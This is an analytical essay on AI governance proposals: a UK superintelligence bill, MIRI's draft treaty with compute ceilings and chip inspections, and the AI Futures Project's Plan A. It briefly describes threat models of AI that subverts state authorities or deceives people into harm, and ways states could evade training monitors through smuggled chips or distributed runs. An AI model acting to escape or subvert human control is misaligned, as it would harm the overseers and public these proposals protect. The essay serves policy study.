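*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which Leahy and Alfour wrote for ControlAI, states the group's position more carefully than the slogan that other AI can continue. It distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, which it defines as all the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing superintelligence. It counts compute and today's AI systems as precursors and stresses how useful they are. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, has led to breakthroughs in biology. AI agents help mathematicians, AI does a large part of software development, and armies use AI in war.

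They conclude from this that a country should ban superintelligence on its own if necessary, because an uncontrollable system threatens whoever builds it. But they say that banning any of the precursors unilaterally would be "a hit to America", so they recommend restrictions on precursors that take effect only once enough countries have joined. For the same reason, they oppose a domestic freeze on data centers, which would weaken the United States while companies moved abroad or turned to better algorithms.

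ControlAI's draft law for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, doesn't follow this advice. It would restrict several precursors three months after becoming law, whatever other countries did. The conflict is only partial, because the essay is mainly about compute and existing systems, and the bill would only monitor compute and would let people keep using existing models. But the bill would unilaterally forbid automated AI research and restrict improvements in four dangerous skills, both of which can be as strategically important as a data center.

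### The bill in Parliament

ControlAI wrote the draft with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member outside the government make a short case for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes his speech, in which he praised AI's promise for science and medicine but said that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool. His distinction between an entity and a tool is close to Aguirre's.

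The bill is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that bills of this kind very rarely do, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support this one on the day Sobel introduced it, saying it was not the "right approach", though it was considering narrower measures on national security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has also rejected the "kill switch" Sobel proposed earlier.

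More than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and ask him to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes the letter and gives November 13 as the date for the bill's second reading, its first full debate. In July, Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill might not produce an international agreement on its own. It could more realistically serve as a model for other legislatures, so it is worth reading closely.

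ControlAI's full draft dates from May 2026 or earlier, so the bill may have changed before it reached the Commons. The central definition did not change in substance. Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quote it after the bill's introduction, and the only difference is that the draft's "capabilities" became "capability". Both also describe controls on precursors but don't quote them in full, so anyone copying those controls should first compare the draft with Parliament's text.

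### What the draft forbids

Section 3 of the draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't mention human-level ability or breadth, so applying it doesn't require deciding which humans to compare AI with. An AI that outperformed every scientist would be legal if it couldn't overcome these authorities.

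More surprisingly, the definition doesn't mention autonomy. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that no human can control, and Sobel calls it a rogue power under nobody's command. Yet section 3 could cover a hacking system under human control that a hostile government used to get around Britain's intelligence services, because the verbs are joined by "or" and "circumvent" might be enough by itself. A court would probably read the definition in light of the bill's title and purpose, but a drafter could remove the doubt by specifying that the system must act without human direction.

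The next three sections name the precursors, and later sections treat each kind differently. *Resources* are measurable inputs such as compute. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of customers, report their capacity, and tell the government about any suspected offense. The draft does not limit how much compute anyone may use.

*Skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four:

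- breaking into computer systems
- persuading or deceiving people into doing serious harm
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire staff, infrastructure or other resources
- designing, making or buying dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or robots that can cause physical harm

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill *independently*, with no meaningful human direction over the important steps. The draft applies the distinction between tools and agents here. Having a person approve everything without looking isn't meaningful direction, because the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". A closely supervised model can still have the skill, since the test is whether it could act independently.

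The list covers some ordinary business. The forecasting AI that made $2 million on Kalshi probably had the third skill, if it traded without real human direction. The fourth skill includes designing unmanned vehicles that can hurt people, which is a large part of modern arms development. The relevant parts of the draft also bind the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence would get no exemption. Except where people stay in charge of the design, this is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that AI for defense would continue.

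*Accelerants* are research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names only one, automated AI research. Section 14 makes it an offense to pursue this aim intentionally, with the same penalties as for developing superintelligence. A person can be imprisoned for up to life, and a company can be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

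The draft distinguishes AI assistance from automation. AI is doing forbidden research if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the work and a person has not specified or approved them before each important stage. A researcher can therefore let AI propose an experiment, approve it, and let AI carry it out. But the rule about "nominal or perfunctory" involvement applies only to skills, not to the approval of research, so a company could argue that approving every stage without reading it still counts as approval. Copying the phrase into section 6 would close most of this gap.

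### How the draft reaches ordinary AI

The parts that matter most for general AI are sections 7, 8 and 13. Section 7 makes it an offense to intentionally work on superintelligence, or to recklessly disregard the risk of developing it or helping someone else develop it. Any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping. Someone accused of an intentional offense cannot use as a defense that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a side effect of research with another purpose. For example, a medical motive would not protect a company that deliberately trained an AI to independently design dangerous pathogens.

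Most developers don't train a model to make it dangerous, so the rule on recklessness would affect them more. Under section 8, a court presumes a substantial risk if someone's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. A developer who trained a model to program better and also made it better at hacking would meet that condition. To convict, the prosecution would also have to show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped.

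Section 13 would define what a reasonable developer has to do by requiring the home secretary to issue regulations on how to avoid improving precursor skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, make sure that training doesn't reward the dangerous behavior, and manage other abilities that are likely to produce "transferable gains" in a precursor skill. For hacking, those other abilities include programming and probably general reasoning. ControlAI evidently knew that dangerous skills improve along with useful ones, and the requirement to manage other abilities is its answer. But "management" could mean anything from writing a report to not training the model.

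The draft does give ordinary AI some protection. Before issuing the rules, the home secretary must give Parliament evidence that they would reduce the risk and restrict no more than necessary. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk, and the government must review its evidence at least every six months. The draft therefore leaves the home secretary to decide how much general AI may improve. When a precursor skill approaches a dangerous level, the home secretary can also stop a developer's work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer has broken no rule.

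Much depends on the word "material", which the draft only partly defines. An improvement is material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's ability. The draft doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an earlier version of the same system, the developer's previous model or the best model anywhere. If it is the best model anywhere, a British company could legally build a system as good at hacking as Mythos, because Mythos already exists. If it is the developer's previous model, the company could not legally catch up with Mythos. The definition applies only to section 13, although sections 7 and 8 use the same term.

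There are also some plain mistakes. The penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to section 13(7), which covers ministerial reviews, instead of 13(9), which contains the offense. A parliamentary committee would quickly correct an error like that, but the missing baseline is a policy choice that could determine whether a company may train its next model.

### Three systems under the draft

Suppose a company wants to develop three systems in Britain: a model that designs proteins, a better coding agent, and the next general frontier model.

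| System | Superintelligence? | Better at a precursor skill? | Automated AI research? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | No | Not while people choose the targets and do the laboratory work | No | Continues, perhaps with filtered data |
| Better coding agent | No | Yes, unless its hacking stays level | Only if it steers AI research without prior approval | Stops, or improves slowly |
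| Next general frontier model | Probably not | Yes, probably in several skills | Yes, if AI chose the methods without prior approval | Stops until the developer can control the skills |

The protein model has the best chance of advancing without the forbidden abilities. It could be misused, because the methods for designing a medicine can also produce a toxin. But a biologist decides what to design, and a laboratory has to make and test it, so the model can't develop a weapon on its own. The regulations might require the developer to leave out data on the most dangerous pathogens, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this kind of filtering can work. Filtering would hinder vaccine research, which needs some of the same data. This assessment would change if the company put the model inside an agent that picked its own targets and ordered materials from suppliers.

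The coding agent is a harder case. Its developer wants it to find and repair faults in large programs over many hours, without a person approving each step. An agent that can do this can probably also find faults in other people's programs and use them to break in. If Moonshot's results are typical, the agent would keep most of its improvement in hacking even if the attack material were filtered out. The developer could not truthfully claim to be surprised by this, since the regulations would already list programming as a source of transferable gains.

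The developer's best defense would be to show that it took every prescribed precaution. Breaking the regulations establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary, but following them doesn't guarantee that the developer will be cleared of it. A cautious company whose managers could face life in prison would want written assurance from the government before it started training. The draft provides for regulations and for reduced liability when a company reports an accident, but it has no license or advance approval that would give the company that assurance.

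A cybersecurity company would face the problem even more directly. Defenders look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems, and they want AI that can do this independently. Training a model to be better at this would arguably be an activity designed to improve a precursor skill, and section 7 does not excuse it for having a defensive purpose. A narrow exception for authorized security testing would legally protect the defenders, but an attacker who stole the model could use it just as effectively.

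The next frontier model would face all of these difficulties. A general advance would probably make it better at hacking, persuasion, earning money and designing technology, any one of which would trigger the presumption of substantial risk. The company would also have to keep a person in charge of each important stage of the research, in an industry where AI already does much of the research. The company could not safely train the model in Britain unless the minister set a very lenient threshold.

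It could still buy access to the same model from an American developer. The draft forbids people to deploy or operate superintelligence, but not systems that have only precursor skills. Section 38 also limits the offenses to work carried out in the United Kingdom. A project counts as British if a substantial part of its technical, computational or organizational steps takes place there, so a London team that trained a model on American computers could be covered. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, would have to move or change much of its work.

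### How much general AI would slow down

The draft would hardly affect narrow scientific and medical systems or the use of existing models. Its ban on automated research would have a moderate effect at first. By METR's figures, removing all AI assistance would slow Anthropic by roughly 40%, but the draft would remove much less assistance because it allows AI to do work that a person has approved. The restriction on precursor skills would slow general models the most, by an amount that depends on how well developers can separate dangerous skills from useful ones.

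A simple formula gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose that one generation of general progress raises a dangerous skill by *t* points, that developers can remove a share *f* of the increase without losing the useful abilities, and that the law tolerates an increase of *m* points. Developers may then make

*m* / (*t* × (1 − *f*)) generations of progress.

With Moonshot's figures, *t* is 57.5 and *f* is about 0.17. If a regulator tolerated an increase of 5 points, a developer could make about 9% of a generation's progress without filtering and 10% with it. Removing 90% of the increase would allow 87% of a generation's progress, and removing 95% would allow more than one and a half generations' worth. The 5-point limit is invented, and hacking scores don't rise as evenly as the formula assumes, but partial filtering clearly allows very little extra progress. A ban can spare general AI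 only if developers can remove nearly all of the increase in each of the four skills.

On present evidence, a strict version of the British draft would nearly halt progress in general models developed under it. This puts ControlAI nearer to MIRI than their public positions suggest. Scher and colleagues openly propose to stop dangerous advances while people keep the safe applications they have now. ControlAI's draft would allow more, because narrow AI could keep improving, and so could general models if their developers found a way to keep the precursor skills from advancing. Developers would have a strong commercial reason, mostly lacking today, to look for a way to do this.

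Defenders of the draft can answer that the minister doesn't have to be strict. The regulations could treat an improvement in hacking as material only when it brought a model close to being able to defeat the state's defenses, which would let most general progress continue for some time. That is a legitimate choice, but it reduces the safety margin. Developers could get the useful gains of the next few models only by also making the models better at hacking on their own, and the regulator would have to stop the developers later, when less time remained and AI was better at AI research.

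Even the strict version would do little to slow AI progress worldwide if only Britain adopted it. Leahy and Alfour object that an American freeze on data centers would lead companies to move their work abroad, and the same objection applies to British limits on skills. The draft tries to address this by requiring the government to seek a treaty that restricts the same resources, skills and accelerants everywhere. If the major powers accepted such a treaty with a low threshold for "material" improvement, general AI would slow down worldwide, even though the treaty's stated purpose would be only to prevent superintelligence.

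## Set limits on training and research that hold

In a draft agreement published for MIRI in November 2025, Scher and colleagues propose halting general AI because they think a narrower ban would fail. They wrote out every article, with numbers and a commentary, so readers can check whether the limits would hold.

### What the draft agreement forbids

Article I forbids superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No examiner could apply this definition in advance. The draft gets around the problem with a presumption that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, then, the limits matter far more than the definition:

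- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first hand over its code and give inspectors access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train without permission.
- Models that predate the agreement stay legal whatever their size, but nobody may give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

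The last rule exists partly because, by mid-2025, there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft doesn't specify whether several training runs on the same old model count together, so a developer could try to split a large run into many small ones. A final text should prevent this.

The next articles concern chips. Nobody may keep more computing capacity than 16 H100s provide outside a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners keep their chips and may still run permitted AI.

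Article VIII restricts research on better methods for training general AI, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and advances in chip manufacturing. A technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which it would monitor, and a prohibited one.

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, remains allowed if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. The technical body could also authorize runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests.

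The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades. They don't settle when it should be lifted, but they suggest several conditions. Research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of success over many years. Experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. A globally monitored project would then proceed cautiously.

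### How far the ceiling lies below current models

The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders-Casar bill's pause would begin. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars, so the limit would bind many startups as well as the largest companies.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
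| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| Largest run of 2026, probably Claude Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 |

The first two figures come from Scher and colleagues. Epoch AI calls its figure for Opus 4 speculative, and in mid-2026 it still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run. The 2026 figure is an informal estimate from the blog post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. Runs above 10²⁶ FLOP are no longer rare. The first was Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

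A model trained with 500 times the compute is not 500 times as capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Still, every leading model of 2026 far exceeds the ceiling, and no developer could legally train a successor to any of them.

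### Why the draft stops development so early

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the compute used to train it, but before training begins an inspector can estimate only the compute. It is hard to know how much compute is dangerous, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why existing forecasts don't help much. Developers use *scaling laws*, formulas that predict from small experiments how well a larger model will guess the next piece of text. Nobody knows which score on that task corresponds to the ability to automate AI research. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both have been improving fast. MIRI describes its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that this is too little compute to produce superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts.

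Uncertainty alone could justify almost any ceiling. MIRI chose 10²⁴ FLOP because people have used models trained with more compute than that for years without a catastrophe, so new models below the ceiling should be safe if methods don't improve. MIRI hopes that the level at which AI becomes unacceptably dangerous is above today's frontier, and it would stop development below the frontier only because it can't tell how far above the danger begins. On this reasoning, a ban on superintelligence requires a halt for as long as nobody can tell where that level is. A test that reliably showed how close a model was to it would let governments raise the ceiling.

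A second argument for the wide margin is that controlling the use of a dangerous model is harder than preventing its training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and with the methods of 2025 it needs much faster connections between them than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore restrict a data center to running models by allowing it only slow cables. They have no comparably simple way to tell an AI debugging a shopping website from one designing a better training algorithm, since both are writing code on the same chips.

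The draft aims to stop development before human-level AI that could automate AI research, because such an AI could find algorithms that need so few chips that limiting compute would no longer work. Governments would then have to supervise how people use AI as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more invasive.

### How better methods erode a fixed ceiling

Even without automated research, algorithmic progress would erode the limit. Suppose that it cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *a* each year. After *n* years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do what would take

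10²⁴ × *a*ⁿ FLOP

with today's methods. Scher and colleagues use a value of 3 for *a*. A legal run would then match a present run of 10²⁶ FLOP after log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years.

To hold capability constant, governments would have to divide the ceiling by three every year. After ten years it would be about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times lower, at roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A home computer performing a hundred trillion operations a second could do that much in two days. Inspectors would then have to watch private computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. They conclude that the agreement must restrict research too.

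A limit on compute alone would still slow AI progress considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Better methods also make training three times as efficient each year, so *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, grows 15-fold. A ceiling on compute would leave only the threefold gain from better methods. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same amount of capability, progress would be about 60% slower.

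That slower progress would also start far behind current frontier models. At a threefold gain, a legal run would not match Grok 4 for 5.7 years, though developers could improve existing models somewhat in the meantime. A ceiling without research restrictions would therefore nearly halt frontier progress for several years and then slow it.

### Newer estimates of the rate

The threefold figure comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a central estimate of 8.4 months for the required compute to halve, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval means a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold.

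Recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year when post-training and better data are included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. A month after the draft agreement appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculated 16-fold to 60-fold a year from models of 2023 to 2025. Its overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

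Epoch AI derives a lower figure, about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, from the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as compute grows. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

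| Yearly gain | Source | Years until a legal run matches today's 10²⁶ | Ceiling needed after five years to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as converted by Epoch AI | 5.7 | 2 × 10²² |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 10¹⁹ |
| 20-fold | MIRI, December 2025 | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The highest estimates probably overstate the erosion that matters for a ban. They measure how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with those trained with more. One way to catch up is *distillation*, in which a small model is trained on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of the compute. Copying a stronger model helps a developer reach the frontier much more than it helps them move beyond it.

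If most gains depend on scale, the ceiling itself would slow algorithmic progress and small secret runs would benefit least, which would weaken the case for restricting research. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion about larger models is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

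The assumed rate of progress matters even before an agreement starts. In November 2025 MIRI imagined that its draft would take effect in one to two years. At 20-fold a year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes 4 × 10²⁶ with 2025 methods, which is nearly the size of Grok 4. By MIRI's later estimate, most of the margin could be gone by the time the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues kept the same thresholds in the 2026 conference version, though they have always presented the numbers as provisional. Anyone who copies the draft in 2027 would need to recalculate them.

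### The 2023 treaty and its falling ceiling

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP two years before MIRI did. It would have required developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP to show that they were following safety rules. If training became three times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP was about nine times as effective by the time MIRI proposed the ceiling, so the same number had become a looser limit.

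Miotti's draft does not restrict research. Instead, governments would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling, and Miotti expected them to lower it as algorithms improved. This approach preserves scientific freedom, but within about a decade it would lead to the problem of home computers.

Each reduction in the ceiling would also outlaw some models that people could legally use the year before. Miotti's draft forbids possessing and using systems above the ceiling, as well as developing them, and its main obligations make no exception for existing models. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, would have been illegal from the start. MIRI can let people keep their existing models because it relies on research restrictions, rather than a falling ceiling, to hold capability steady.

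The 2023 treaty also banned human-level AI outright. In that respect it was much closer to MIRI's halt than to ControlAI's current campaign for a ban that would still allow other AI.

### Checking compliance through chips

A government that gives up its own AI projects will want proof that its rivals have done the same. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification, inspectors need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do.

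New chips are fairly easy to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors could follow chips from a few factories to the data centers that install them.

Existing chips are harder to find, especially in small groups. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long a cluster would take to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and how easily governments could find the cluster.

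| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | High; satellites can see the building and its power lines |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Lower; detection starts to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Probably not reliable |

Large clusters are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find, which helps the scheme. A hidden group of 16 chips would need two years to complete one training run at the ceiling. Under the draft, countries have 120 days to register every cluster larger than that, but according to its appendix, the smallest clusters are expected to take until the second year.

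Cheaters might combine small clusters. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips have about as much capacity as a cluster of 1,000, and if they could work together without losing efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. With common methods, ordinary internet connections are too slow for this, which is why the draft restricts research on distributed training. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which could supply such a scheme. In 2026 MIRI published follow-up projects on catching distributed training and on using slow connections to prevent training.

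Once inspectors have located the chips, they must check what the chips are doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They cannot yet do this remotely because current chips lack secure enough monitoring features. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One verification scheme would require special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data center that could check sensitive work without exposing it.

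Until then, the draft requires on-site inspectors, and owners must switch off any chips the inspectors cannot verify. So although the agreement permits existing AI services, a company could temporarily lose the use of its chips because nobody could prove they were not training a model.

### Models that already exist

The draft's permission to keep using existing models rests on an assumption Scher and colleagues stated in August 2025, that existing AI did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute substantially to creating superintelligence. By October 2026, according to METR's estimates, Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI use. If the treaty took effect now, people could keep using models that speed up AI research that much.

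By MIRI's own reasoning, governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training. They could withdraw the most capable models, which would break the promise that people can keep the AI they already have, or they could inspect how people use them. AI companies already check for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know whether this monitoring is comprehensive or would remain reliable for more capable models. This is the most serious way the draft is out of date, and it also supports their warning that waiting would make an agreement harder to enforce.

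Existing models can also improve without further training, by computing for longer before they answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that rapid growth in this kind of computing would derail rules based on training compute. Another version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says only that such growth could undermine them.

The potential gains from using more compute when a model runs are large. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a 100-fold increase improves performance as much as a roughly 10,000-fold increase in compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the data behind this comparison are thin. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 10-fold each year. At that rate, the same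 budget buys 25 to 100 times as much after two years.

The agreement would slow this fall in prices by restricting research on chips and algorithms. However, its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts. The technical body would test for such improvements and could lower the training thresholds in response, but lower thresholds would not affect models people already have. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon.

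### New methods that need few chips

Steady algorithmic progress gives governments time to adjust, but a sudden advance might not. The transformer was equivalent to about two years of average progress arriving at once, and a comparable invention could make the thresholds obsolete before the technical body noticed. An approach outside today's neural networks might need far less computing power from the start. People learn from much less data than AI models do, so more efficient methods are evidently possible.

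The draft therefore lets the technical body restrict other approaches to AI if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Enforcing this would mean monitoring people rather than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

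A law could still be effective against most of them. Researchers generally want legal jobs, funding and publications. Participants in a large secret project could also expose it, and the draft agreement promises protection and asylum to those who do. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working with ordinary computers might escape notice. Their agreement is therefore much better at preventing a bigger version of today's AI than at preventing an unexpected invention.

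### The cost to scientific freedom

The research restrictions would be severe. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, and auditors from both countries could work inside selected organizations. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

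Their main precedent is nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in private. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. AI knowledge is also harder to keep secret, because it is already spread across companies and universities, and much of it is public.

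The exception for applied research may be hard to maintain. Engineers invented the transformer for machine translation, which would have looked like a specific application in 2017, and it became the basis of general AI. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would have to examine a good deal of applied work. The restrictions on chips could reach even further. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI, but they also want to restrict advances in making AI chips, and some of the same manufacturing processes make smartphone chips.

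The best answer to these objections is that the alternatives may be more intrusive. If algorithms keep improving, governments must eventually monitor ordinary computers or accept that the ban will fail. Restricting the work of thousands of specialists may be preferable to monitoring everyone. How soon governments would face that choice depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 2.2-fold a year, governments could start by limiting chips and have several years to see whether research restrictions were necessary, compared with about two years if they improve 10-fold a year.

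### How long the limits could last

Even supporters of a halt don't expect it to work forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it can't, because researchers would eventually find more efficient methods or someone would evade the ban. It recommends using the time before then to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, so that they could work out how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues propose a more conventional program of alignment research and institution building. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but could be too short.

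The agreement could also end abruptly, because the chips would still exist. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a country that seized 100,000 H100s from a monitored site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, a rule enforced by sanctions and, as a last resort, military action. Destroying all AI chips would give other countries far more warning, perhaps a decade, but would also end the uses of AI that the agreement is meant to preserve.

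If the agreement survived, how long it remained effective would depend on how well the research restrictions worked. If they cut the yearly gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, a legal run would match one of today's 10²⁶ runs after about 11 years instead of 4. To make the ceiling last 25 years without lowering it, governments would have to hold the gain to 20% a year.

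## Slow capabilities without forbidding superintelligence

The AI Futures Project doubts that a complete halt could last for decades, so it would rather use a short one to prepare for superintelligence. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China stop training new models in 2029, resume under shared rules, and allow superintelligence in 2040. Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. Both plans limit capabilities and still expect superintelligence, so they are good tests of whether a government can slow AI without forbidding anything.

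### Plan A step by step

Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story. The group that wrote it, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes that the American government decides wisely and tries to predict how everyone else would really respond. It gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, a Japanese summary, dates the main stages as follows:

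1. In 2029, the United States and China agree to stop training new models. Customers keep using the existing ones.
2. By 2030, most other countries have joined.
3. From 2030 to 2035, companies train new models under a limit on capabilities, which ends up at the level of top human experts.
4. From 2035 to 2039, the limit stays there while researchers work on alignment.
5. From 2040, governments lift the limit, provided they are satisfied that superintelligence would be safe.

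Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which two countries would publicly declare their computing power before training stopped. To check these declarations, the two governments would trace chips through the manufacturers' sales records and move them to licensed data centers that both sides audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. When training resumed, both countries would raise the capability limit at the same time and by the same amount.

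Companies would also have to publish their research, including how they train their models. Kokotajlo expects this to improve safety research and expose dangerous practices, and in the scenario, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The weights of the best models would stay secret. The group's reason, quoted by hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, is that a hidden project could use published weights to start its own intelligence explosion.

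Even with the limit in place, the scenario's economy changes faster than any in history. It grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries then agree to cap growth at one doubling a year, which would make an economy 32 times larger in five years. AI replaces about 85% of human labor by 2035, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

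These numbers rest on the assumption that AI and robots can replace people in nearly every kind of work within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the effects of AI to take decades, would reject that assumption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also finds the economic projections too optimistic, though "not crazy", and thinks the plan would still make sense with much smaller gains. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes the more modest claim that today's models could support years of innovation and growth once there are enough data centers to run them. A government that accepts only this claim can still expect growth during a pause in training.

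### Why Plan A doesn't stop for good

The group's main reason for not stopping indefinitely is that treaties lapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If governments did nothing during a halt, they would face the same race again when it collapsed, perhaps with worse relations.

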